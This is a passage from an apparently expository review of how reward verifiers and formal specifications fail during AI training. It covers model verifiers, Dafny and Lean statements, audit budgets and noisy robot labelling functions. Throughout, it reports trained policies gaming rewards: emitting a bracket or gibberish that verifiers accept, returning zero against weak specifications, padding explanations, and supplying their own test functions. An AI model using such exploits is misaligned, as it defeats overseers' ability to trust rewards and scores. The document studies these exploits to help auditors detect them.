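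Fine-tuning the small language model to be a better verifier raised its precision on the answers that the rules had rejected from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with it scored only 55.6. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for it fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both. On another collection of problems, the fine-tuned verifier led to a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 without the fine-tuning.

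### Why accuracy did not predict robustness

Huang and colleagues tested how common this weakness was by trying 13 kinds of deceptive answer on 471 problems. The table shows two of these kinds, an empty symbol and a prefix asserting that the answer is correct. Precision and recall are for answers the rules had rejected.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Fooled by empty symbol | Fooled by prefix |
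|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| Small model, after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

General-Verifier has the same precision as xVerify-3B and better recall, but the prefix fooled it about a hundred times as often. An auditor who chose between them by accuracy would have picked the one more vulnerable to the prefix.

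Accepting a curly bracket as a correct answer doesn't lower a verifier's accuracy on a test set of ordinary models' answers, because those models never answer a mathematics problem with a bracket. During training, however, the policy determines which answers the verifier checks. If a bracket passes 29.5% of the time, a policy that can solve only one in five hard problems gets more reward on average by writing brackets than by attempting the problems.

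xVerify-3B is a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict directly. The other three are generative and write out some reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a deceptive answer can steer that reasoning, and that a verifier trained only to separate right from wrong learns to ignore irrelevant text. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout. This is encouraging, but it is one run with one design, and a stronger policy might find something that the 13 patterns missed. The original small model shows why that caution is needed. Empty symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time, but the policy never exploited this in training, perhaps because it was too weak to discover the trick.

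Rule-based verifiers tend to reject right answers, while model-based verifiers are more likely to accept wrong ones. Rejecting right answers slows learning and favours answers in a standard format, but it is rarely dangerous. Accepting wrong answers gives the policy something to exploit. An auditor should therefore sample a rule-based verifier's rejections to see how many were right answers, and concentrate on a model-based verifier's acceptances, including its verdicts on junk that no genuine attempt at the problem would contain. It also helps to have an independent judge regularly mark a sample of answers during training, since that is how the team caught the divergence.

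DeepSeek had already chosen rules for the reasoning tasks of its R1 model. It explained in its 2025 report that neural reward models may be hacked during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes extra computing power and complicates the process. The collapse at iteration 450 supports the first reason, but the hybrid's 2.3-point gain shows that using rules alone can mean a lower score. DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests, where no rule could grade the answer.

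Checking answers with a model-based verifier in this setting is easier than scoring essays with a reward model, because the verifier can compare each answer with a reference. The results may well understate the risk when no reference exists.

### A proof checker with weak specifications

Rule-based verifiers can be very precise in mathematics because they check against a known correct answer. A program verifier doesn't need one, because it proves that code meets its specification for every possible input. But wrong programs still passed when Tan (2026) used the verifier for the Dafny language as a reward in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis.

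The tasks were programming problems translated into Dafny. Each consisted of an English description, a formal specification and an empty method for a 7-billion-parameter model to fill in. The reward was 1 if the program passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. To prevent the crudest forms of cheating, a further check gave 0 to any program that altered the specification or told the verifier to skip the proof.

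The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. This includes partial credit for failed programs that compiled, so the share of programs that passed was between 53% and 58%. The lower figure assumes that every failed program compiled, which gives (0.581 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 53%.

Tan then examined five held-out tasks whose outputs the system had logged throughout training. The accepted programs were often very short and soon stopped changing between checkpoints, even though the model was supposed to be learning to write algorithms. Tan found the reason in the specifications. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned zero. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, a × b − a − b + 1, and the model called it.

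Tan counts both as specification hacking, but they are different faults. In the first task, returning zero is wrong but still earned the reward, so the task contains a loophole. The farm program is correct, and the fault in that task is that it taught the model nothing. This matters for measuring skill, but not for judging whether the reward favours bad behaviour. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise came from either fault.

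To repair the data, Tan had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate every task for how faithfully the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Using these ratings, the filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection. It kept only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source, though some of the rest were dropped just for being easy.

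Training on the filtered tasks went much less well. The 7-billion-parameter model's held-out reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end. That final average is low enough that it could in principle come entirely from programs that compiled but failed verification. Tan then trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts at each task and see the verifier's error messages between attempts. By the end of training, its programs passed verification on 31.1% of tasks.

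The 9.7% and 31.1% figures come from two different systems, with different models, numbers of attempts and measures. The larger system started at 5.4%, so training did help it. But it didn't learn much about repairing proofs. In the logged held-out attempts, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first try.

The verifier worked correctly throughout, so testing it would not have revealed the flaws, which were in the specifications. Some benchmarks for the proof checker Lean also have flawed specifications. Once Tan looked at the right line, it was obvious that "at least zero" does not describe a packing problem. Being able to see the fault in a single line is an advantage over a reward model, but the training set contained 618 tasks, and the weak specifications were found only after the run. An auditor with limited time could start with the tasks that have the shortest accepted programs, or submit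 a constant to each task before training.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that guards more thoroughly against programs that cheat the verifier. It gives partial credit for each part of a proof, but the list of parts is fixed in advance so that a model cannot earn credit for proving something trivial. A program that verifies only after weakening its specification scores below an honest partial attempt, and one that assumes what it should prove scores below no submission at all. The share of held-out programs verified on one benchmark rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. However, the system takes the specification as given, so a program that returned zero for Cowbell Packing would still earn full marks.

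### Damaging an exact reward one part at a time

Tan could see that some specifications were weak, but had no exact measure of how much they distorted the reward. Arunkumar and colleagues did have one in their access-control setting, where a computer can score every explanation exactly. They trained a small language model on each degraded version of the reward for 150 steps. The model's true score on held-out programs was 0.731 at the start. Where there are two numbers, they come from two runs:

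| Reward used in training | True score at the end | Score reported in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |
| Is the decision right? | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors in reading citations | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
| Exact, with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619, 0.458 |
| Language model reads the citations | 0.865 | 1.000 |

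The reward for sufficient features led to reward hacking in the strict sense. It had no penalty for irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations until they cited seven or eight features when about three mattered. A reward that checked only whether the explanation included the important features also lacked this penalty and led to the same padding.

The reward for the right decision failed for another reason. The training method samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Almost every answer had the right decision and scored 1, so in 137 of the 150 steps no answer scored above average and the model learned nothing. Someone reading this reward could not tell how soon it would stop being useful.

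Random errors did about as much damage as padding, but an overseer would have noticed them because the reported score was also low, whereas with padding it was nearly perfect. A high reported score did not prove hacking, since it was also 1.000 in the run with a language model as judge, which did no measurable harm. That judge ranked explanations fairly well, with a selection error of 0.09, which the team measured only after the run. This was a single training run, but it counts against any general rule that a neural component makes a reward unsafe.

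The team found a rough formula for the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with training on the exact reward:

damage ≈ β × s × u.

Here s is the selection error, the chance of preferring the worse explanation, and u is the share of training steps on which the answers in a group received different scores. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic rewards, which overrate explanations on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the predicted damage is 0.22 for an optimistic reward and 0.09 for a pessimistic one.

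When the team repeated the work with different software and hardware, the constants fell to about 0.57 and 0.18. Rewarding sufficient features still did harm in all ten repeat runs, and the harm was clear in seven. Optimistic rewards still did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same selection error, but the estimates are too uncertain to show how much more. An auditor can therefore tell that a reward is likely to be hacked, but can't yet predict how badly.

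Both the number and the direction of a reward's errors matter to an auditor. The most dangerous case is a reward that overrates something the policy can easily do more of, such as citing another feature. An auditor can look for this by padding good answers and scoring them again, much as Liu and colleagues did with altered attempts in their citation audit. The final evaluation can also reward padding. On 14 real access policies, the padded model got the highest summary score of any version, because citing almost everything raised its recall more than it hurt its precision.

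### Where to spend a few strong checks

Sometimes a trustworthy check exists but takes too many resources to run on every answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, asked how to use a limited number of strong checks during training. Every answer gets a lighter check, and some of those that pass also get a strong one, such as a complete test suite. The designer has to decide which answers get the strong check and what reward to give those it exposes as hacks.

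The choice of answers follows from how group-based training works. The push towards an answer depends on how far it stands above the rest of its group. In a group of 16 where k answers pass the cheap check, the push on each of them is

√(15(16 − k)/(16k)).

This is 3.75 if only one answer passes, 0.97 if eight do, and 0.25 if fifteen do. A hack on a problem the model usually fails therefore has far more influence than one on a problem it usually passes, so Li and colleagues examine whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out.

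The size of the penalty matters just as much. In the programming tasks, an answer that passes earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. If a group has four hacks that pass and twelve ordinary failures, the average reward is 1.25, so training pushes towards each hack with a strength of 2.25. Giving the exposed hacks 0.5, like any other failure, makes all sixteen rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. Giving them −2.5 lowers the average to −0.25, so training pushes away from each hack with the same strength of 2.25.

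The experiments started from models that were already hacking in about a quarter of their answers. In the programming tasks, they did so by supplying their own test function for the grader to run, a relative of the cheating on software tests seen in other models. Each audit rule could examine a third of the passing answers and used the −2.5 penalty:

| Answers examined | Hacking in the last 10 of 40 steps |
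|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single answers | 46–56% |
| Random whole groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with fewest passes first | near zero |

The last method suppressed hacking in all three runs and used about half as many strong checks as either random method, because there were fewer passing answers to examine once the hacking stopped. Without the reversed penalty, examining a fixed number of low-pass groups worked no better than examining random ones. The method worked with a budget of 20% of passing answers but failed at 10%, with hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs. In one run, a stronger correction made the 10% budget sufficient.

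The models trained with random group checks hacked about half of the held-out programming problems, but their accuracy on those problems was not detectably different from that of the models that had stopped hacking. To tell the two apart, an overseer would have had to look at how the answers passed.

Random sampling, the usual way to audit a large set of records, gives an unbiased estimate of how much hacking there is. To prevent hacking, however, these results suggest that auditors should first check the rare successes on problems where most attempts fail. The same rule could apply when a reward model scores the attempts, but Li and colleagues tested only coded checks, on two kinds of task and over 40 training steps.

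They also assumed that the strong check was always right. If a complete test suite has a gap, answers that exploit it keep their full reward while other hacks lose theirs, so training will push the policy towards the one kind of cheating that goes undetected.

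## Whether a formal specification says what was meant

The strongest check available for a program is a proof. If a verifier accepts the proof, the program meets its specification on every possible input, including inputs that no tester would think to try. But the proof doesn't show that the specification matches what the designers wanted. A verifier can't check that, because the designers' intent would have to be written in a formal language, and that would be another specification to check. This specification gap affects every reward given for satisfying a formula, since training can settle on any behaviour that satisfies the formula, intended or not.

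### Bugs in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that coordinate several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, most of them in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, and a few in the specifications or the verification tools. None was in the proved protocols. The proofs relied on assumptions that were false on real machines. A reward's labelling function is like the unverified code, because it connects a formula's symbols to real events.

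Attempting a proof can also expose mistakes in the specification itself. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) notes that the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, had to revise its formal specifications extensively to match the intended behaviour. It also cites industrial studies in which faulty specifications made up a substantial share of the problems found during proof attempts. A failed proof leads people to check both the program and the specification, but they have no such prompt once a proof succeeds. This may be why Goldweber and colleagues could still find ten specification bugs in systems that their developers had finished verifying.

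### Errors in Lean statements

The record is much larger in mathematics. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in a language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each proof. AI systems now search for Lean proofs on a large scale, and developers train some of them on whether the kernel accepts their proofs. If a statement has an unintended easy proof, these systems are likely to find it.

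*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. It contains 1,642 open problems, 2,923 results that mathematicians have already settled, and 2,994 supporting statements, many of which only test that a definition works. A misformalisation is a formal statement that does not say what its author meant. Contributors have fixed 291 of them:

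| Kind of error | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation: the Lean text alters or omits part of the source | 140 (48%) | A condition in the source is missing, which makes the statement false |
| Semantic: Lean's definitions differ from what the writer expected | 103 (35%) | "All coefficients are odd" covers coefficients that are always zero |
| Implicit convention: the source leaves something unsaid | 23 (8%) | The source means "for all large enough N" |
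| Reporting: the problem changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) | "Equal to" replaces "at most" |
| Syntactic: Lean groups the symbols differently | 9 (3%) | A bracket is in the wrong place |
| Mathematical: the source itself is wrong | 1 (0.3%) | A missing upper bound allows trivial answers |

Only nine fixes corrected slips of notation, like the brackets that changed the meaning of the coffee formula. The example about coefficients shows why semantic errors are harder to see. On paper, the polynomial 3x² + x + 5 has three coefficients, all odd. In Lean, it has a coefficient for every power of x, and those of x³, x⁴ and so on are 0, which is even. The definition therefore excluded every polynomial, and any theorem about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true. A reader who knew the mathematics perfectly but Lean slightly less well could easily have approved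 the definition.

Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, and the project also audits its statements with AlphaProof, an AI prover from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements throughout the collection, and people inspect the results. Most of these results reveal misformalisations. If a prover quickly settles a conjecture that experts have failed to settle for decades, or disproves a special case known to be true, the Lean text is probably wrong.

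An auditor can attack a reward in the same way. The attack has an advantage over attacks on a reward model because the prover supplies a proof that the unexpected solution exists, and a person only has to decide whether it was intended. The method finds errors that make a statement easy to settle, but it would miss a version that is slightly weaker than intended and still very hard.

Formalisation has also improved some of the original informal statements. Paul Erdős's Problem 978 began as a one-line question. After several attempts to write it in Lean, contributors realised that it needed extra conditions, including that a number in the question must not be a power of two.

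### Why 291 is not an error rate

People made the 291 repairs while the collection was growing. Dividing 291 by 7,559 gives 3.8%, but that isn't the share of statements that are wrong, because one statement can need several repairs, one faulty definition can make many statements wrong, and nobody knows how many errors remain.

The closest available estimate of an error rate comes from an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from everything except the open problems. At least 14 were unfaithful to their source. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 22%. Half of the sampled statements only test definitions, develop basic theory or come from textbooks. Most such statements have known proofs, which makes errors easier to catch, so the rate for research-level statements may well be higher.

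For an overseer, the effect of an error matters as much as the error itself. Seven of the 14 flawed statements had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard to prove as the originals. Four were impossible to prove, so no proof could ever earn a reward based on them. Only three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. On this evidence, statements that reward proving less than was intended are much rarer than flawed statements overall.

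### Subtraction that stops at zero

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks that developers use to test AI provers in Lean. Counting copies and revised editions, the audit covered 13 versions with about 10,000 problems. The team's software produced 4,833 findings, most of which are warnings, for example that a formula might divide by zero. For 398 of the findings, it also produced a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

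These figures are not error rates either, because one statement can trigger several warnings and copies repeat each other's flaws. Many warnings are also harmless. A language model that reviewed the warnings for the benchmark ProverBench dismissed 35% of them. ProverBench also accounts for 208 of the 398 certified faults, and it has 199 findings about axioms, which a prover may cite without proof.

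Many of the other warnings concern arithmetic. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 is 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark compares the set M of all numbers a² + 1 with the set N of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1, which comes from b = 2. The correct answer is that M is a proper subset of N.

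The Lean version uses natural numbers. It computes b² − 4b first, and the result can't go below 0:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value of b² − 4b + 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Value in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In Lean, N is therefore {5, 10, 17, …}, while M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so N is actually a subset of M. The theorem is false because 2 belongs to M but not to N, even though the Lean text copies the formula in the question symbol for symbol.

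An error can also make a theorem too easy to prove. A problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerns an endless word that repeats every N letters, where N is the smallest such number. An early Lean version required that the word not repeat after any smaller number of letters. Those numbers included zero, and shifting a word by zero letters never changes it, so no word could meet the condition. A prover could therefore derive any conclusion from it. The benchmark's developers have since corrected the statement.

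To see how such faults affect test scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Weak statements raise scores instead, so in a benchmark with both kinds of fault, the errors can offset each other and produce a plausible score. In training, false statements could waste attempts and weak ones could reward too little work.

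The team also asked language models to compare Lean statements with their English originals, using 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. At that accuracy, a language model can narrow down what people have to read, but they still have to check the statements it flags. Newer models may do better.

### Erdős problems 124 and 480

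Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, the AI prover Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean. The problem starts with different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is the sum of three numbers, one whose digits are all 0 or 1 in base 3, one in base 4 and one in base 7. For example, 6 = 1 + 5 + 0, where 5 is "11" in base 4.

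The problem has two versions. In the one Aristotle proved, the last digit of each number may be 1. In the version from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, each number must also be divisible by its base or by a chosen higher power of it, so the last digit is always 0. That version also requires the bases to have no common factor. Google DeepMind lists the two as separate statements in its collection.

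The last digit makes a great difference. A number whose digits are all 0 or 1 is a sum of different powers of its base. The task is therefore to build every integer from the powers of 3, 4 and 7, which are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, using each at most once. If last digits of 1 are allowed, a short proof works for any suitable bases:

1. Take the powers in increasing order. Suppose that the ones taken so far add up to S and can produce every integer from 0 to S.
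2. Let x be the next power. For each base d, the powers already taken are 1, d, d² and so on, stopping just before some power dᵐ that is at least x. They add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding these sums for all the bases and using the condition above gives S ≥ x − 1.
4. Since x is at most S + 1, including it leaves no gap, and the powers now produce every integer from 0 to S + x. Repeating this covers all the integers.

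The harder version leaves out the 1s. The smallest power of the bases 3, 4 and 7 is then 3, so nothing produces 1 or 2, and the argument fails at the start.

In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom said he considered the proof correct and that Erdős did ask the easier question, in two fairly obscure collections from 1997. He also speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder question and miswritten it. Bloom's account does not support Ammanamanchi and colleagues' description of the case as a misformalisation. The Lean statement did at first contain an unintended extra condition, according to *Formal Conjectures*, but Aristotle's proof did not need it. The remaining doubt is about which question Erdős meant to ask.

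Problem 480 is a clearer case of misformalisation. It concerns an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and whether infinitely many pairs of whole numbers m and n satisfy

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 × n).

The right-hand side is defined only when n is not 0, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the Lean version instead required m not to be 0. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so choosing n = 0 turns the condition into |xₘ − xₘ| ≤ 0, which is true for every m. This gives infinitely many pairs, which proves the Lean statement without solving the original problem.

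An overseer could have caught the error in problem 480 by comparing the Lean text with the original question. An overseer who did the same for the easier version of problem 124 would have found nothing wrong, because Erdős had published that question too. To recognize that it was the easier version, someone had to know the earlier paper and wonder which question Erdős cared about.

### Solvers find the badly stated problems first

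The gap also appears when nobody uses a formal language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The agent wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 promising answers and found that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had intended.

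The other 50 correct answers, or 79%, solved a different problem from the one intended. Usually the agent had read a technical term in a legitimate sense that differed from the website's convention, which the researchers had not told the agent about. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out of the problem statement. The final check, on what each problem meant and whether someone had already solved it, took longer than any other part of the project.

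The 79% does not mean that most of the problems are misstated. A solver that tries every problem will succeed mainly on the easy ones, and a misstated problem is often easier than the intended one. Suppose that 10% of a collection is misstated, and that a solver succeeds on half of those problems but on only 2% of the rest. The misstated problems it solves then make up 5% of the collection and the correctly stated ones 1.8%, so about 74% of its successes are on misstated problems.

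Training on a collection of specifications selects for errors in the same way. Even if an overseer checks a random sample and finds few errors, the policy may earn much of its early reward from the errors that remain, as probably happened with the weak Dafny specifications in Tan's experiment. A second sample, drawn from the specifications the policy has learned to satisfy, would be much more likely to contain those errors.

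Some questions have no single correct formal version. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several mathematical definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that an AI prover disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remained open. The original wording of problem 728 allowed trivial answers, so the website's users worked out what Erdős had probably meant. An AI system then solved the repaired version, and the mathematician Terence Tao described the result as a solution "in the spirit of the problem", as the users had reconstructed it.

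### Verified programs with little to verify

Language models now write many specifications as well as the programs that have to meet them. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method in which a model solves Python exercises by first writing a program in Dafny, the verified language from Tan's experiment. On one well-known benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs.

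Only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained a postcondition, a statement about the result that the verifier has to prove, and 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the accompanying specification. For the 94.7% without a postcondition, the verifier had proved properties such as that the program would eventually stop, but not that its answer was right. On two harder benchmarks, about 10% of accepted programs had a postcondition, and fewer than 3% had one that referred to the specification.

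Vempaty and colleagues stress that 1.9% is the share of programs with a certain structure and does not measure how many specifications were meaningful. A good postcondition can refer to no separate definition, and a postcondition can refer to a definition that is always true. The model was also following its instructions, since the example in the original method's prompt had no postcondition. The 99.1% figure should not be read as a measure of correctness.

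The team's system rejects any program whose postconditions do not refer to the specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. The paper gives an example of how a weak definition could produce such failures, though they can have other causes, including faulty tests. In the example, a function should return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition refers to a definition called MaxCorrect. That definition accepts any number that is at least zero, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. An overseer who skimmed the code might trust the name and never read the definition. Running the definition on deliberately wrong answers, as the SpecRL researchers did, would expose the problem.

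### What remains trusted when the statement is right

Even if the formal statement is perfect, an overseer has to trust the software that accepts the proof. Older versions of Lean had a bug that could make a theorem appear to pass when the kernel had never checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a more striking example. It shows a few lines that Lean marked as a correct proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean's kernel was not at fault, but the supposed proof used an option that also trusts Lean's compiler, and the compiled version of one function behaved differently from its logical definition. This produced a contradiction, from which anything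 can be proved. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days of the report. A careful reader could have spotted the trick before the fix, because Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and the list included the extra trust in the compiler.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open problems, deals with such risks by using Comparator, a separate checker maintained by the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator starts from a trusted copy of the statement and treats the submitted proof as untrusted. It confirms that the proof is of exactly that statement, that the definitions the statement depends on are unchanged, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard assumptions. The kernel then rechecks everything from the beginning, outside the environment where the AI worked.

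According to Adamczewski and Bloom, this leaves three things to trust: the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox that isolates the submission. All three stay the same across problems, so each user's testing helps the others. But each problem needs a new statement, which only a few people may have read. For the benchmark, Bloom reviewed every statement that an automatic system had translated into Lean. An overseer who uses a well-tested checker should therefore probably spend most of the available time reviewing the specifications.

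### From theorems to helpfulness

Mathematics is close to the best case for a formal specification. Its terms have agreed definitions, many of them already in Lean's library, and a typical statement is only a few lines long. When a prover finds a trivial solution, experts can usually agree that nobody intended it. Yet in a random sample from a carefully reviewed collection, at least 14 statements in 100 did not match their source.

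An aim such as helpfulness lacks most of these advantages. No library contains a definition of a helpful answer, and people may disagree about what counts as helpful as widely as the three psychiatrists did about mental health advice. "Density" had at least three possible meanings, but each was exact, and mathematicians could say which one a proof had settled. A designer who formalises "helpful" has to choose among meanings that nobody has listed. The result will probably match people's intent no more often than Lean statements do.

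A missing case can matter less in a reward than in a theorem. Overlooking a single case, such as n = 0, can make a whole theorem trivial, but a reward that doesn't cover some rare situation may do little harm as long as training never leads the policy there.

Auditing practices from formal mathematics carry over to reward specifications better than the error rates do. Reward designers can write small test cases with known answers, as contributors to *Formal Conjectures* do for each new definition. They can also ask someone else to write the specification before anyone knows which behaviour will have to satisfy it. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, appeared in 2026, *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean statement of the conjecture. A formal proof could then confirm the counterexample against wording that nobody had chosen to suit it.

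Repairs to a formal statement are also as easy to check as repairs to reward code. The fix for problem 480 replaced one letter, and any reader can see what changed.

These advantages are greatest where an aim has definite boundaries. For example, a shop's refund assistant might be told "Never refund more than the customer paid." That rule is about as precise as a theorem, and a few test cases would reveal most mistakes in its formal version. The instruction "Explain the decision kindly" has no comparable formal version, so a designer who wants to reward kindness in explanations needs another way to judge it.

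## Readable rules that rest on learned parts

An overseer can read every rule in a reward specification and still not know when it will give reward, if a neural network judges whether the rules are satisfied. For example, a reward for kind explanations can keep "the explanation is kind" as a written rule and have a network judge whether each answer satisfies it. Robots that see through a camera need a similar arrangement even for much simpler concepts. The coffee reward machine gives reward based on the symbols *coffee*, *office* and *plant*, but a camera produces pixels, and the labelling function that turns pixels into symbols is often a trained network.

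### From camera to symbol

Suppose the network has a 1% chance, at each step without coffee, of reporting *coffee* anyway. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After a false report, the machine moves to "carrying coffee", and the robot earns 1 for being in the office empty-handed.

Training can teach a robot to exploit this error. A robot that starts in the office and waits there gets its reward one step after the first false report. With false-report rate p and discount factor γ, the expected return from waiting is pγ/(1 − γ(1 − p)). For p = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is about 0.08, compared with 0.31 for a twelve-step delivery. With γ = 0.99, the return from waiting rises to about 0.50, which is higher than the return from any actual delivery that takes more than 70 steps. An overseer could check all 16 cases of the coffee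 machine without finding this loophole.

A sensor's accuracy can also be misleading when the event it detects is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. Two of the floor's 108 squares have coffee. Visiting each square once produces, on average, 1.98 true reports of coffee and 1.06 false ones, so a report of coffee is correct only about 65% of the time.

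In one experiment, the same researchers replaced their simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They measured each classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.59 for the decorations that the robot must not touch. The rule against touching them therefore depended on the least reliable label. Even agents with a correct, handcrafted reward machine fell short of the best possible performance.

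### Errors that repeat

Camera errors are rarely independent. A brown lamp that looks like a mug today will probably look like one tomorrow, so a robot can get false reports repeatedly by returning to the lamp. The robot may therefore have a reliable loophole even if the error rate averaged over the whole building is tiny.

Repeated errors also mislead an agent about its own progress. An agent with unreliable labels can track the probability of each state the reward machine might be in. The usual update treats every label as new evidence. In another example from the paper on noisy environments, the robot stays on one square while the coffee sensor keeps firing. The probability it assigns to having coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing new.

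*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) describes a household robot that must make sure three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. If it treats each step outside the kitchen as a new one-in-three chance that the dishes are clean, after ten steps it will estimate the probability at 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%, when the true probability is still one in three.

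Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, trained agents on this task and others. Training used the true rewards, so only the agents' view of their own progress was unreliable. They still behaved badly:

- In the kitchen task, agents that treated labels as independent often stayed in the hallway.
- In a mining task, such agents dug repeatedly in one square. They rated the chance of gold there at 30%, and a second dig seemed to raise it to 51%.
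- Other agents rounded each probability to yes or no. They often dug up worthless iron pyrite from a square they rated 60% likely to hold gold, then went straight to the depot.
- In a driving task, agents that rounded often reversed through a red light. Their only camera faced forwards, so they could not see the light's colour while reversing.

The driving task did penalise running a red light. An overseer who checked that the rule was present and that training applied it correctly would have found nothing wrong with the reward.

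The most successful method trained a network to estimate the reward machine's state directly from everything the agent had seen. Its agents performed about as well as agents with perfect labels. In three of the four tasks, the network learned from 2,000 episodes that included the true labels and machine states. The network works for only one reward machine, so a designer who fixes a rule in the text may have to retrain and retest it. This makes a written reward harder to repair and removes some of its advantage.

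When sensors are noisy, a rule that matches the task description more closely can even work less well. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents a method that learns a reward machine from unreliable labels. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct handcrafted one. False reports could push the handcrafted machine towards "task complete" at every step, and the learned machine slowed this movement. An overseer who compared the two machines with the English description of the task would have chosen the handcrafted one.

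The method also had trouble with long tasks. With labels that were right 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. If each of five labels is right 80% of the time, all five are right only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, so the method gets few correctly labeled examples of success.

### Vision models as labelling functions

True rewards are often unavailable in training. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues train a labelling function on correctly labelled recordings, then use its output to compute the agent's reward. Errors in the function's labels become errors in the reward, which the agent can learn to exploit.

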